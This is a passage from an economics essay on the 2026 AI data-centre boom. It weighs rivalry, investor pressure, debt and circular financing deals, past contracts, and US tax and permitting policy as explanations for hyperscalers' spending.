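Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the race to improve AI models. When a developer improves its model, it takes some of its new revenue from rivals. Economists call this business stealing, and it gives a developer more reason to invest than society has. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a commentary in the Stanford Economic Review, applies this argument to AI and concludes that companies invest too much because they ignore the profits their rivals lose. But a better model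 also benefits people in ways its developer can't charge for, which gives the developer too little reason to invest. Whether developers invest too much or too little depends on which effect is larger.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the ratio of business stealing to the benefits the developer doesn't capture. If prices are set to maximise current profit, and demand has the standard mathematical form that the paper assumes, the ratio is:

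(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

Here s is the share of each leading developer, and s₀ is the share of everything else, including freely available models. Three leading developers had about 27 per cent each, leaving 19 per cent, so the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. At that ratio, if one leader wins 100 customers, 74 come from the other two and 26 from elsewhere. Business stealing is smaller than the uncaptured benefit, so the race produces too little investment. Society would value a small improvement in a model 17 per cent more than its developer does.

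This formula cannot give a ratio above 1, whatever the market shares. The direction of the result therefore comes from the assumptions about demand and pricing, just as excessive spending comes from the structure of a contest. Zhang and colleagues also try other estimates of how strongly customers react to prices, combined with profit margins from 40 to 80 per cent, and get ratios between 0.15 and 0.89. These results support the conclusion better because these versions could have given a ratio above 1.

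The two papers differ in several assumptions:

| | Rungcharoenkitkul | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What companies invest in | Data centres and chips | Improvements to AI models |
| What they compete for | A few dominant positions | Sales they have to win again with each release |
| How rivals react | Each company's spending depends on the others' | The main calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed |
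| What failure costs | Debts and forced sales of equipment | Not included |

Holding rivals' strategies fixed matters because each improvement may be worth its cost if no rival responds, while the full series of moves and countermoves costs too much. Zhang and colleagues check this with a small game in which developers choose when to release models. They find that society would still benefit from more frequent releases than competition produces, but the game has a clear solution only for some release costs.

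The two papers differ on whether the race between the companies is bad for everyone else, not on whether the companies are racing. Both could be right about their own subject. If five companies each buy chips to run the same failed experiment, society pays five times for the same knowledge, but it might also benefit from faster improvement in the best models.

### Building capacity to keep newcomers out

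A company can also build data centres to discourage others from entering the market. The economist Avinash Dixit explained how this works in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). A newcomer has to recover the full cost of its equipment, but an established company with idle machines has already paid for them.

On the cost estimates for a 1 GW campus, a newcomer needs to earn about $2.80 per GPU-hour if its chips last five years. An established company with idle chips would gain by renting them out at any price above their running cost, and electricity costs only about 20 cents per GPU-hour. This makes a threat to cut prices believable. A newcomer that expects such cuts may stay out, in which case the established company never has to make them. In 1945 an American appeals court found that Alcoa, the dominant aluminium producer, had kept out competitors partly by repeatedly expanding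 its capacity ahead of demand.

Little about the cloud companies in 2026 fits this strategy. It requires spare capacity, but Google and Microsoft say they have too little for their existing customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also rent chips to OpenAI or Anthropic, which compete with them. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave have entered the market, and SpaceX now rents out computing power. AI chips go out of date quickly, so capacity built in 2026 would do little to deter a company considering entry in 2032.

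Companies might do more to exclude rivals by reserving scarce inputs, such as grid connections and advanced chips. A rival can't use electricity that Google has already reserved. The BIS report warns that shortages lead companies to lock in future capacity through long contracts, which can amplify over-investment. But a company that only feared running short would sign the same contract, so the contract is little evidence of an intent to exclude rivals. Better evidence would be a clause forbidding a supplier to serve competitors, or a company paying to keep a grid connection that it had no plans to use.

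### Whether the companies react to one another

In the simple contest, a company doesn't always raise its spending after a rival does, so checking for that response is an unreliable test of rivalry. Suppose four of the five firms in the earlier example raise their combined spending from $640 billion to $740 billion. The fifth does best by cutting its own from $160 billion to about $120 billion, because winning has become too expensive. All five would raise their spending together if they came to believe the prize was larger.

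The regret calculation predicts that companies will do more to match their rivals' building. When a rival builds spare capacity, dissatisfied customers can switch to it, so L rises for every other company. Rivalry can therefore make a company follow its competitors or hold back, depending on whether it mainly fears losing customers or overpaying for a small chance of winning.

The hyperscalers' spending forecasts tend to rise together. Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 on 22 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). About a week later, Meta raised the bottom of its range from $125 billion to $130 billion, according to Tangermann's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (2026). This timing doesn't show that Meta was following Alphabet. Large listed companies report their results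 at about the same time every quarter, so their announcements would cluster even if they never looked at each other's plans. A week is also too short to find a site, order chips and arrange power for another $5 billion of construction, so Meta must have planned most of the change earlier.

In October, Meta's forecast rose and Microsoft's fell. This doesn't fit the pattern of companies matching one another's totals, but the changes were small and the year was nearly over. Forecasts for 2027 will be more informative because the companies still have time to change those plans.

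Cloud companies' spending can also rise together because they share customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for much of the backlog, each buy computing from several of them. If Anthropic's sales grow faster than expected, it may order more from both Amazon and Google, and both would then raise their spending without reacting to each other. The timing of cloud companies' forecasts is therefore nearly useless as a test of rivalry, and a company without cloud customers offers a better one.

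### Meta and Apple

Meta had no large cloud business when it began this spending, and still had none in October 2026. But in July Zuckerberg said that Meta would sell some of its AI technology to other businesses, according to Tangermann. In October it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, which managers described as comparable to ChatGPT and Claude at programming and at financial and legal problems. Meta also offers consumers Muse, an agent that can shop, buy cinema tickets and make appointments, though Zuckerberg said he did not know how they would react to it.

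These products may eventually bring in a lot of revenue, but they came after most of the commitments. Muse needs so much computing power that Meta expects it to become profitable only after a tenfold improvement in efficiency and a large increase in its revenue. Meta spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter, or 54 per cent of its revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). An analyst whom Tangermann quotes compared this spending to Meta's unsuccessful investment in virtual reality, because in both cases the company spent before it had proof of demand.

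People mostly use Meta's apps on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) presents the AI spending as Zuckerberg's attempt to own the whole system this time. If people start asking an AI agent to choose products for them, the agent's owner could decide whether they ever see Meta's advertisements. Meta therefore stands to lose a lot if a rival owns that agent, even though it has no cloud customers.

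Apple has largely stayed out of the race to build data centres. It spent $12.7 billion on capex in its financial year to September 2025, which is roughly what Meta spent every five weeks in the third quarter of 2026. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its own models on Google's Gemini models. News reports put the price at about $1 billion a year, a tenth of the annual cost of a 1 GW campus.

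Apple built less than Meta even though it could easily have afforded a few campuses. It has less to fear than Meta because it controls the phone and AI companies want access to its users, so its L was smaller. Its C was probably larger, because it has neither a cloud business nor Meta's enormous advertising system and would have had less use for surplus AI chips. The regret calculation therefore correctly predicts that Apple would build less.

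The customer explanation also predicts that Apple would build little, since Apple doesn't rent out computing power. In 2024 Axios described both Apple and Amazon as less directly involved in the race to build the best models. Amazon has since become the largest spender of the four companies in Fitzgerald's count, while Apple remains a small spender. Amazon's cloud customers explain that difference better than a race between models does.

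Meta is the exception among the large spenders, so it provides the best evidence that something besides customers drives construction. Rivalry is one possible reason. Another is Zuckerberg's belief that superintelligence is close. He controls most of Meta's votes, so he can act on that belief with the company's money more easily than a chief executive could at Apple. Apple's managers may also expect less from AI.

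### Rivalry or shared optimism

Shared high expectations can lead companies to build at the same time. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investment by the five largest American technology firms to infer the firms' expectations. They assume that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, and calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the projected increase in investment through 2027.

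Heavy spending on data centres is better evidence that a company expects an AI boom if the company is building to earn new profits. A company may instead build to protect profits it already has, as Google might to stop people replacing its search engine with a chatbot. It could then spend heavily without expecting a boom, because it would otherwise lose an existing business. High spending shows that a company has a lot at stake, but not which of these motives it has.

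The two explanations predict different behaviour if a company's rivals stopped building. A company optimistic about AI would keep building for the expected profits, perhaps more slowly, while one driven by rivalry would cut back sharply. Nobody can test this across the whole industry, but an accident or a court order might delay one company's data centres without changing the outlook for AI. If the other companies then changed their research budgets, they would probably be responding to their rival's delay. Changes in their spending on cloud capacity would be weaker evidence, because they might build more just to serve customers the delayed company had turned away.

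Planning documents from before a decision would also help. If they showed that managers enlarged a campus in response to a rival's announcement while their forecasts of sales and model performance stayed the same, that would be nearly conclusive evidence of rivalry. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about Google is evidence of this kind for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but no comparable document is public for the campuses under construction in 2026.

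Companies' attitudes to shared limits may also indicate whether rivalry is driving construction. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model that helps explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who worked on the model, suggests that a firm may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. By the same logic, a company that felt forced to build might welcome a cap on everyone's data centres, whereas one that expected each new campus to be profitable would usually oppose it. However, asking for regulation commits a company to little, and the company with the most chips might support a cap to preserve its lead. Support from a company that was behind would be better evidence of rivalry, since a cap would make it harder for that company to catch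 up.

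## Investors, lenders and suppliers

Managers of a listed company may also build because shareholders want them to. Investors who expect AI to be very profitable may pay more for shares in a company that is preparing for it, and managers usually own some of those shares. Lenders and suppliers have also become more important, because the hyperscalers now spend more cash than their businesses generate, and some of the firms that fund the shortfall earn money from every new data centre.

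### How shareholders reacted to higher spending

On 29 April 2026 Alphabet and Meta both beat analysts' expectations for revenue and profit, and both raised their spending forecasts for the year, Alphabet by $5 billion and Meta by $10 billion. Before trading opened the next day, Alphabet's shares were up about 6 per cent and Meta's were down roughly 9 per cent, according to Sherwood News' *A tale of two capex increases*. The difference suggests that shareholders don't simply reward companies for spending more on AI.

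Share-price reactions can serve as small experiments because the price already reflects what investors expect, so mostly news moves it. Economists first subtract the part of the movement that the whole market explains:

abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1 per cent on a day when the share falls by 9 per cent, the abnormal return is −7.8 per cent.

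The method works badly when several pieces of news arrive together, as they do on results day. Google reported 63 per cent growth in cloud revenue and confirmed that it would start delivering its own chips to other firms. Meta reported its first fall in daily users since 2019, the Chinese government had blocked its purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and Zuckerberg had no clear answer about returns. Meta was worth more than $1 trillion, so a 9 per cent fall cut its value by over $90 billion, at least nine times the $10 billion of extra spending. Even shareholders who thought Meta would waste all of that money must also have been reacting to something else, perhaps to what the increase implied about later years.

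In October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 9 per cent in after-hours trading after its revenue, earnings per share and operating profit all fell short of forecasts. Its capex for the quarter was $51.4 billion, less than the $55.1 billion analysts expected, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, was negative for a second quarter, at −$9.1 billion. Long-term debt had risen in a year from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst whom Wheatley quotes, said that AI spending had previously hurt only Alphabet's cash flow but was now starting to reduce its profits. Alphabet also repeated its plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, so the fall in its shares may partly reflect worry about future spending.

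Managers' later decisions are better evidence of their motives than the share price. After its shares fell in April, Meta raised the bottom of its spending range in July and again in October. Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July and kept the higher figure even though its shares fell. Managers who were building to lift the share price in the short term would have slowed down. Zuckerberg's voting control lets him ignore unhappy shareholders, and Alphabet's founders have similar control. They may still think shareholders will be grateful in five years, which can't be tested by looking at one day's trading.

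### The profits that would justify the spending

To find how large a productivity boom would justify the spending, Wachter and Wachter start in 2022, when the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion, and assume this only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25 per cent a year. The companies would then have owned about $620 billion of equipment and buildings. Actual and projected spending for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion. Some of this replaces old equipment and the rest enlarges the stock, by a factor of:

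(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.69

In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much capital only if the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive. The enlarged stock would be worth about $1.67 trillion, and each dollar of it would have to earn 40 cents a year: 25 to replace worn-out equipment and 15 for investors. The total would be about $670 billion a year before depreciation, about $420 billion more than the original stock would have to earn on the same terms. The 40 cents is higher than the 25 cents in the earlier break-even calculation mainly because investors here require a higher return and everything wears out within a few years.

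The result depends heavily on 2027, which accounts for 44 per cent of the spending. No company had issued formal guidance for that year when the paper appeared. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a factor of about 2. Amazon's spending alone implies a factor of 2.0 and Oracle's 6.1, so Oracle is betting far more heavily for its size.

This method can't show whether the companies are building to please investors, because it assumes that they invest only as long as each dollar pays for itself. Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may share in a bubble, or may each expect a market share that they can't all win. Either would produce the same spending with a smaller rise in productivity.

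Shareholders also had high expectations. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid dividends of only 1.06 per cent of their market value. Wachter and Wachter calculate that those dividends would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to give investors a real annual return of 8 per cent.

### Developers that raise money on growth

A young AI developer depends much more on investors than Alphabet does, because it may spend more than it earns for years and need their money to grow. Its revenue can't grow far without more chips, so a contract for future capacity makes its growth forecast easier to believe. A more believable forecast can increase the developer's valuation, which lets it raise more money and sign larger contracts.

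Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026. Its funding announcement that spring, carried by the Singaporean state investor GIC, also listed its deals with Amazon and SpaceX and a new one for 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. In November it went public at $83 a share, above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

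That valuation was about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If investors eventually valued the company at five times revenue, it would need $300 billion a year just to be worth $1.5 trillion. At the roughly $10.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt that OpenAI earned in 2025, earning that much would take about 29 GW, more than half of the capacity of all American data centres in March 2026. More efficient models might need much less capacity, but shareholders who paid $83 were implicitly counting on a great deal of construction.

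A developer could therefore be tempted to sign contracts mainly to impress investors. However, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange capacity years before it knew its revenue, and that it planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites these remarks alongside the much larger obligations Anthropic has taken on since. Anthropic's customers were already reaching usage limits in spring 2026, so it had a reason to sign apart from impressing investors.

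### How lenders pay for a campus

Until 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending out of operating cash flow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, describe the change since then as a move from cash flows to debt. The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and had already issued more by the middle of 2026. These figures come from the finance academic Stefan Hepp, who maps the debt in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

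| Type of debt | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans to specific projects and data centres | $250 billion |
| Private credit (Hepp's own estimate) | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Specialist cloud firms' loans secured on GPUs and other assets | $35 billion |

A company can avoid borrowing in its own name by leasing a site from a property developer or by sharing ownership with investors in a joint venture. The partners in a joint venture often set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one deal. The SPV borrows against the tenant's rent, and its debts are legally separate from the partners' own.

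Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines these methods, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes:

1. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20 per cent.
2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 by selling bonds that mature in 2049.
3. Beignet pays for construction with this money and the owners' contributions.
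4. Meta rents the campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases.
5. Beignet uses the rent to repay its bondholders.

Morgan Stanley arranged the bond sale, and the investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025). About 90 per cent of the project's funding is debt, far more than an investment-grade company would normally carry on its own balance sheet. Lenders accepted this because Meta promised to protect them. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year lease, but the campus then goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Meta must also start paying rent in 2029 even if construction is late, and cover costs above 105 per cent of the budget, according to an investor's notes on the deal (findvalue23, in *Study*).

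So Meta will pay either the rent or the cost of leaving, but American accounting rules let it keep both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The credit rating agency Moody's, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, including $660 billion off their balance sheets.

Beignet pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta pays through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted this cost to protect its credit rating and share price, since investors value it like a fast-growing software company instead of one that owns heavy infrastructure. This is plausible because, for a company worth more than $1 trillion, preventing a half per cent fall in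 the share price would be worth about $5 billion. Meta also gained some freedom to leave, though the guarantee limits the value of that freedom.

Hyperion is therefore good evidence that investors influence how Meta pays for a data centre, but much weaker evidence that they are the reason Meta builds one. Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name, so the project did not depend on Blue Owl's money.

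### When suppliers help customers to buy

Anthropic needed more outside help. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors then agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying and a sale of the chips didn't raise enough.

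The interest rates show how much risk lenders saw. The largest part of the debt with Broadcom's promise pays 5.75 per cent, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 per cent. Suppose the whole difference compensates lenders for an extra yearly chance, q, of losing everything:

(1 − q) × 1.085 = 1.0575

This gives a yearly chance of default, q, of about 2.5 per cent, or 12 per cent over five years. If lenders expected to recover half their money by selling the chips, the yearly chance would be about 5 per cent. Part of the difference compensates lenders for uncertainty and for being repaid last, so they may have thought a default less likely than this. Either way, they thought the customer would probably pay. However, Hepp points out in the Chicago Booth article that Broadcom's promise is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because a collapse in AI demand would also hurt Broadcom's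 sales.

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer money that comes back as sales. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in $18 billion by October 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If $5 billion of Amazon's investment returns as payments for computing that costs Amazon $3 billion to provide, Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit, and it also owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares. Because the $5 billion in cash has come back to Amazon, it has in effect exchanged $3 billion of computing for shares whose value depends on whether Anthropic succeeds.

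An outsider could not tell from that sale whether anyone besides Amazon wanted the computing. The sale would also make both companies look healthier, since growing sales support Anthropic's valuation and a higher valuation makes Amazon's stake worth more. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon valued that stake at about $74 billion in its April 2026 filings, before some of the later investments.

Amazon's investment is too small for most of Anthropic's demand to be circular. Its $18 billion would cover only 16 per cent of Anthropic's commitment. In the spring Amazon also promised to invest up to $20 billion more, but even if none of that is included in the $18 billion, the total would cover only about a third. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost as much as Amazon had invested in over three years. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but sales covered about 97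 per cent of its operating costs. The cloud companies' marketplaces handled 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year, but the buyers of software sold through a marketplace are usually businesses other than the cloud company. So outside customers were paying for most of Anthropic's demand in 2026.

Other arrangements deserve more suspicion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic covers its chip rent with $42 billion of Broadcom notes, on which 9 per cent interest compounds instead of being paid in cash as it falls due. A debt on those terms grows by 54 per cent in five years. Even if the chips are in constant use, their installation doesn't show that Anthropic can afford them yet. Google has more protection, since it can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A supplier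 that only wanted to inflate its own sales would have little reason to set such a condition.

Nvidia also supports its customers. In September 2025 it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, through early 2032. BCLP's *Keep the "Infra" in AI Infra* (2026) discusses a $500 billion financing push that Nvidia was behind by August 2026. Suppliers have an incentive to offer such support because they are paid for the chips even if the data centre later loses money. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect much of the profit from AI to go to chip and memory makers, because customers can switch between AI models easily while developers have few other places to buy advanced chips. They also note that Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, are rationing orders. Nvidia therefore has little need to create demand by supporting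 customers, although it may still want to help smaller ones so that it depends less on the hyperscalers.

### Spending that past contracts require

Some construction in 2026 results from decisions managers made years earlier. Once a company has signed a contract for chips, power or rent, it may have to pay even if its plans have changed.

The revenue a campus needs to be worth completing depends on what its owner has already paid for. On the earlier cost estimates, a 1 GW campus needs about $10.2 billion a year to justify building it from nothing. Once the building and power supply are finished, their cost can't be recovered, and filling the campus with chips makes sense at about $8.5 billion a year. If a contract also obliges the owner to pay for the chips, the main cost it can still avoid is electricity, at $0.7 billion a year. The owner of a nearly finished campus would therefore open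 it even if it regretted building it.

Anthropic reported commitments of $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November, up from $895.4 billion a week earlier. Of the newer total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. The first year's payments are about equal to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company could meet them from savings if it had to, since it had $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

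Anthropic's $895.4 billion in reported commitments includes some payments it may not have to make and omits others. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves about $680 billion that is harder to avoid. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total. Contract terms vary widely. For example, either side can end the agreement for SpaceX's chips, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

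Long computing contracts are risky for Anthropic because its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But short contracts are expensive, and $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter took Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter to a loss, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A developer that expected to keep growing would then have good reason to sign longer contracts.

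Alphabet's commitments come to about $1.08 trillion. Rijo reports that they include the $924 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have yet to begin. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate, though they also cover things like electricity and video rights. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It may have to pay if a tenant at one of those sites fails, so it has a reason to keep the tenant in business.

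Because of these contracts, Alphabet's spending in 2027 will be poor evidence of what its managers believe that year. If they lost confidence in AI, the first sign would be fewer new contracts, and construction would fall only later. The contracts don't explain the boom by themselves, because the managers had reasons for signing them. To find those reasons, researchers would need to study what the managers knew when they signed.

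### Whether the boom is a scheme to enrich insiders

Some people think the boom is a deliberate bubble, in which insiders talk up AI, collect their money and leave others with worthless buildings. Many insiders do make money before anyone knows whether the data centres will be profitable.

| Who gains | How they gain | What they lose if the boom ends |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that arrange bond sales | Fees when the bonds sell | Future fees, and little on bonds they have sold |
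| Managers of private credit funds | Fees on the money they manage | Investors, future fees and the value of their own firms |
| Chip suppliers | Payment for each order | Orders, and money they have guaranteed |
| Developers' founders and staff | Selling shares | The value of the shares they keep |

According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), staff at Anthropic could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. This is almost no evidence of a scheme, because employees who have had most of their wealth in one company for years would want to sell some of it even if they were sure the company would prosper. The 10 per cent limit also left them with most of the risk.

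Insiders have not gained reliably, either. Lyall's *Blue Owl Capital is betting billions on AI data centres* reports that Blue Owl's share price has halved. The Information reported that the firm also had to sell $1.4 billion of assets to repay investors who wanted to leave its funds, although worry about loans to software companies was part of the reason. If the boom collapses, shareholders stand to lose far more than lenders. Hepp's stress test in the Chicago Booth article puts the fall in AI-related shares at $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and the losses on loans at $60 billion to $140 billion. Founders who still hold most of their shares would be among the biggest losers, and any public rescue would be more likely to protect lenders than founders.

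Proving that a bubble was deliberate would require evidence that insiders privately expected the data centres to fail while telling investors the opposite. The telecoms boom produced a case of this kind. Qwest, an American telecoms company, exchanged network capacity with other firms and improperly booked the sales as immediate revenue. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, sold $52 million of shares in 2001 after colleagues had warned him that the company would probably miss its public targets, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. For AI, the equivalent would be internal forecasts far below the published ones, secret side agreements that cancel a customer's obligation to pay, or chips that a customer bought with its supplier's money and never switched on. No such evidence has come out against the leading developers or the hyperscalers.

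A crash would not prove that anyone had planned it, either. In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) argues that the boom is near its end. He predicts disappointing productivity gains and lists cash shortages at key AI firms among four warning signs. Anthropic's $131 billion has since made that sign less convincing, but even if he is right about the rest, investors can overpay for something that its sellers also believe in. Caballero (2026) shows how excessive optimism could, without anyone intending it, even leave the economy with useful capital after share prices fall.

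The fees may still do harm even without a conspiracy. A lender that plans to sell its loans to other investors has less reason to check whether a data centre will find tenants, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that lenders are starting to make data centre mortgages on this basis. Lenders that each want only to earn a fee can together finance buildings that a more careful lender would have refused.

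## Government policy and rivalry with China

Governments can encourage construction through tax breaks and quicker permits, which make data centres cheaper. Fear of falling behind China may also give companies, or the officials who approve their plans, a reason to want data centres built. These explanations need separate evidence, because a company may take every available tax break without considering China.

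### What the federal tax break is worth

A company deducts the cost of its equipment from its taxable profit, usually over several years. American tax rules put computers in a five-year class, according to *Figuring Depreciation Under MACRS*. The standard schedule, printed in a Cengage textbook, spreads the deductions over six tax years because it treats equipment as if the owner bought it halfway through the first.

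The tax law that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost in the first year, which is called full expensing or 100 per cent bonus depreciation. The IRS describes the change as permanent, for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. With the corporate tax rate at 21 per cent, $10 billion of chips and servers reduces the owner's tax bill as follows:

| Year | Share deducted, ordinary schedule | Tax saved, ordinary schedule | Tax saved, full expensing |
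|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $420 million | $2,100 million |
| 2 | 32% | $672 million | – |
| 3 | 19.2% | $403 million | – |
| 4 | 11.52% | $242 million | – |
| 5 | 11.52% | $242 million | – |
| 6 | 5.76% | $121 million | – |
| Total | 100% | $2,100 million | $2,100 million |

The total tax saving is the same either way. Full expensing gives the company an extra $1.68 billion in the first year, which it repays through higher taxes over the next five, so the tax break works like an interest-free loan. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, the slower savings are worth $1.84 billion in first-year money, so the company gains about $260 million, or 2.6 per cent of the price. The 2025 change was worth less than this, because companies could already deduct 40 per cent at once under the old rules, according to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025).

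For a 1 GW campus with $28 billion of computing equipment, the gain comes to about $730 million, less than 2 per cent of the full $41 billion. The law also introduced a quick write-off for buildings, but Brosy explains in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* that it covers only factories and buildings used for certain other kinds of production. Owners of other commercial buildings generally deduct the cost over 39 years.

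The extra cash in the first year may matter more than the gain. A campus owner with enough taxable profit would have $4.7 billion more in hand that year, which is useful to hyperscalers that now spend more cash than their businesses generate. A developer that makes a loss has no tax to save yet, though a profitable landlord that owns the chips might pass on some of the benefit by charging lower rent.

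Brosy reports that bonus depreciation increases investment, particularly among small firms and firms short of money. He cites an official estimate that restoring it will cost the government $363 billion over ten years. But the Tax Policy Center, where he works, expects bonus depreciation and two related tax breaks together to raise investment across the economy by only 1.5 per cent. By comparison, the four largest hyperscalers increased their spending by 84 per cent in a single year.

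In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed denying full expensing to most AI data centres. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that his bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, although it would reduce yearly revenue from 2034 as companies claimed postponed deductions. They work for the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment. Their central estimate assumes that the bill would affect only $65 billion of investment in 2027, far less than the hyperscalers plan to spend. The true sum could be several times larger, but most of it would still be tax that the government would otherwise collect later.

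### State tax breaks and faster permits

State exemptions can be worth more than the federal tax break. If a state waives a 6 per cent sales tax, the owner saves $600 million on $10 billion of equipment, and saves again whenever it replaces the chips. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites figures from the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First showing that Texas gave up more than $1 billion of revenue to data centres in 2025 and Virginia more than $700 million in 2024. The few states that have calculated their returns found that they lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on these exemptions. Many local governments waive property tax too. Crook County in Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centres, gave up $29 million in 2024 through property-tax exemptions for companies.

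These exemptions influence where companies build. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Much of that investment could have gone to another state with a similar offer, so the exemption explains Virginia's share of American data centres better than the national total. If every state charged 6 per cent tax, a 1 GW campus would cost about 4 per cent more. That might stop a doubtful project, but it would matter little to a company with customers waiting.

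Faster permits may be worth more than either tax break, because electricity limits construction in many places. If a company has finished $13 billion of buildings and power equipment and waits a year for a grid connection, the delay costs about $1 billion at an 8 per cent annual cost of capital, before counting lost sales.

On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which should shorten such delays. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law limits environmental reviews and lawsuits over permits, and expands federal power to approve large transmission lines. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years. Little of the text concerns AI, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves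 milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to opening new sites. But other provisions aim to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need.

### The case for out-building China

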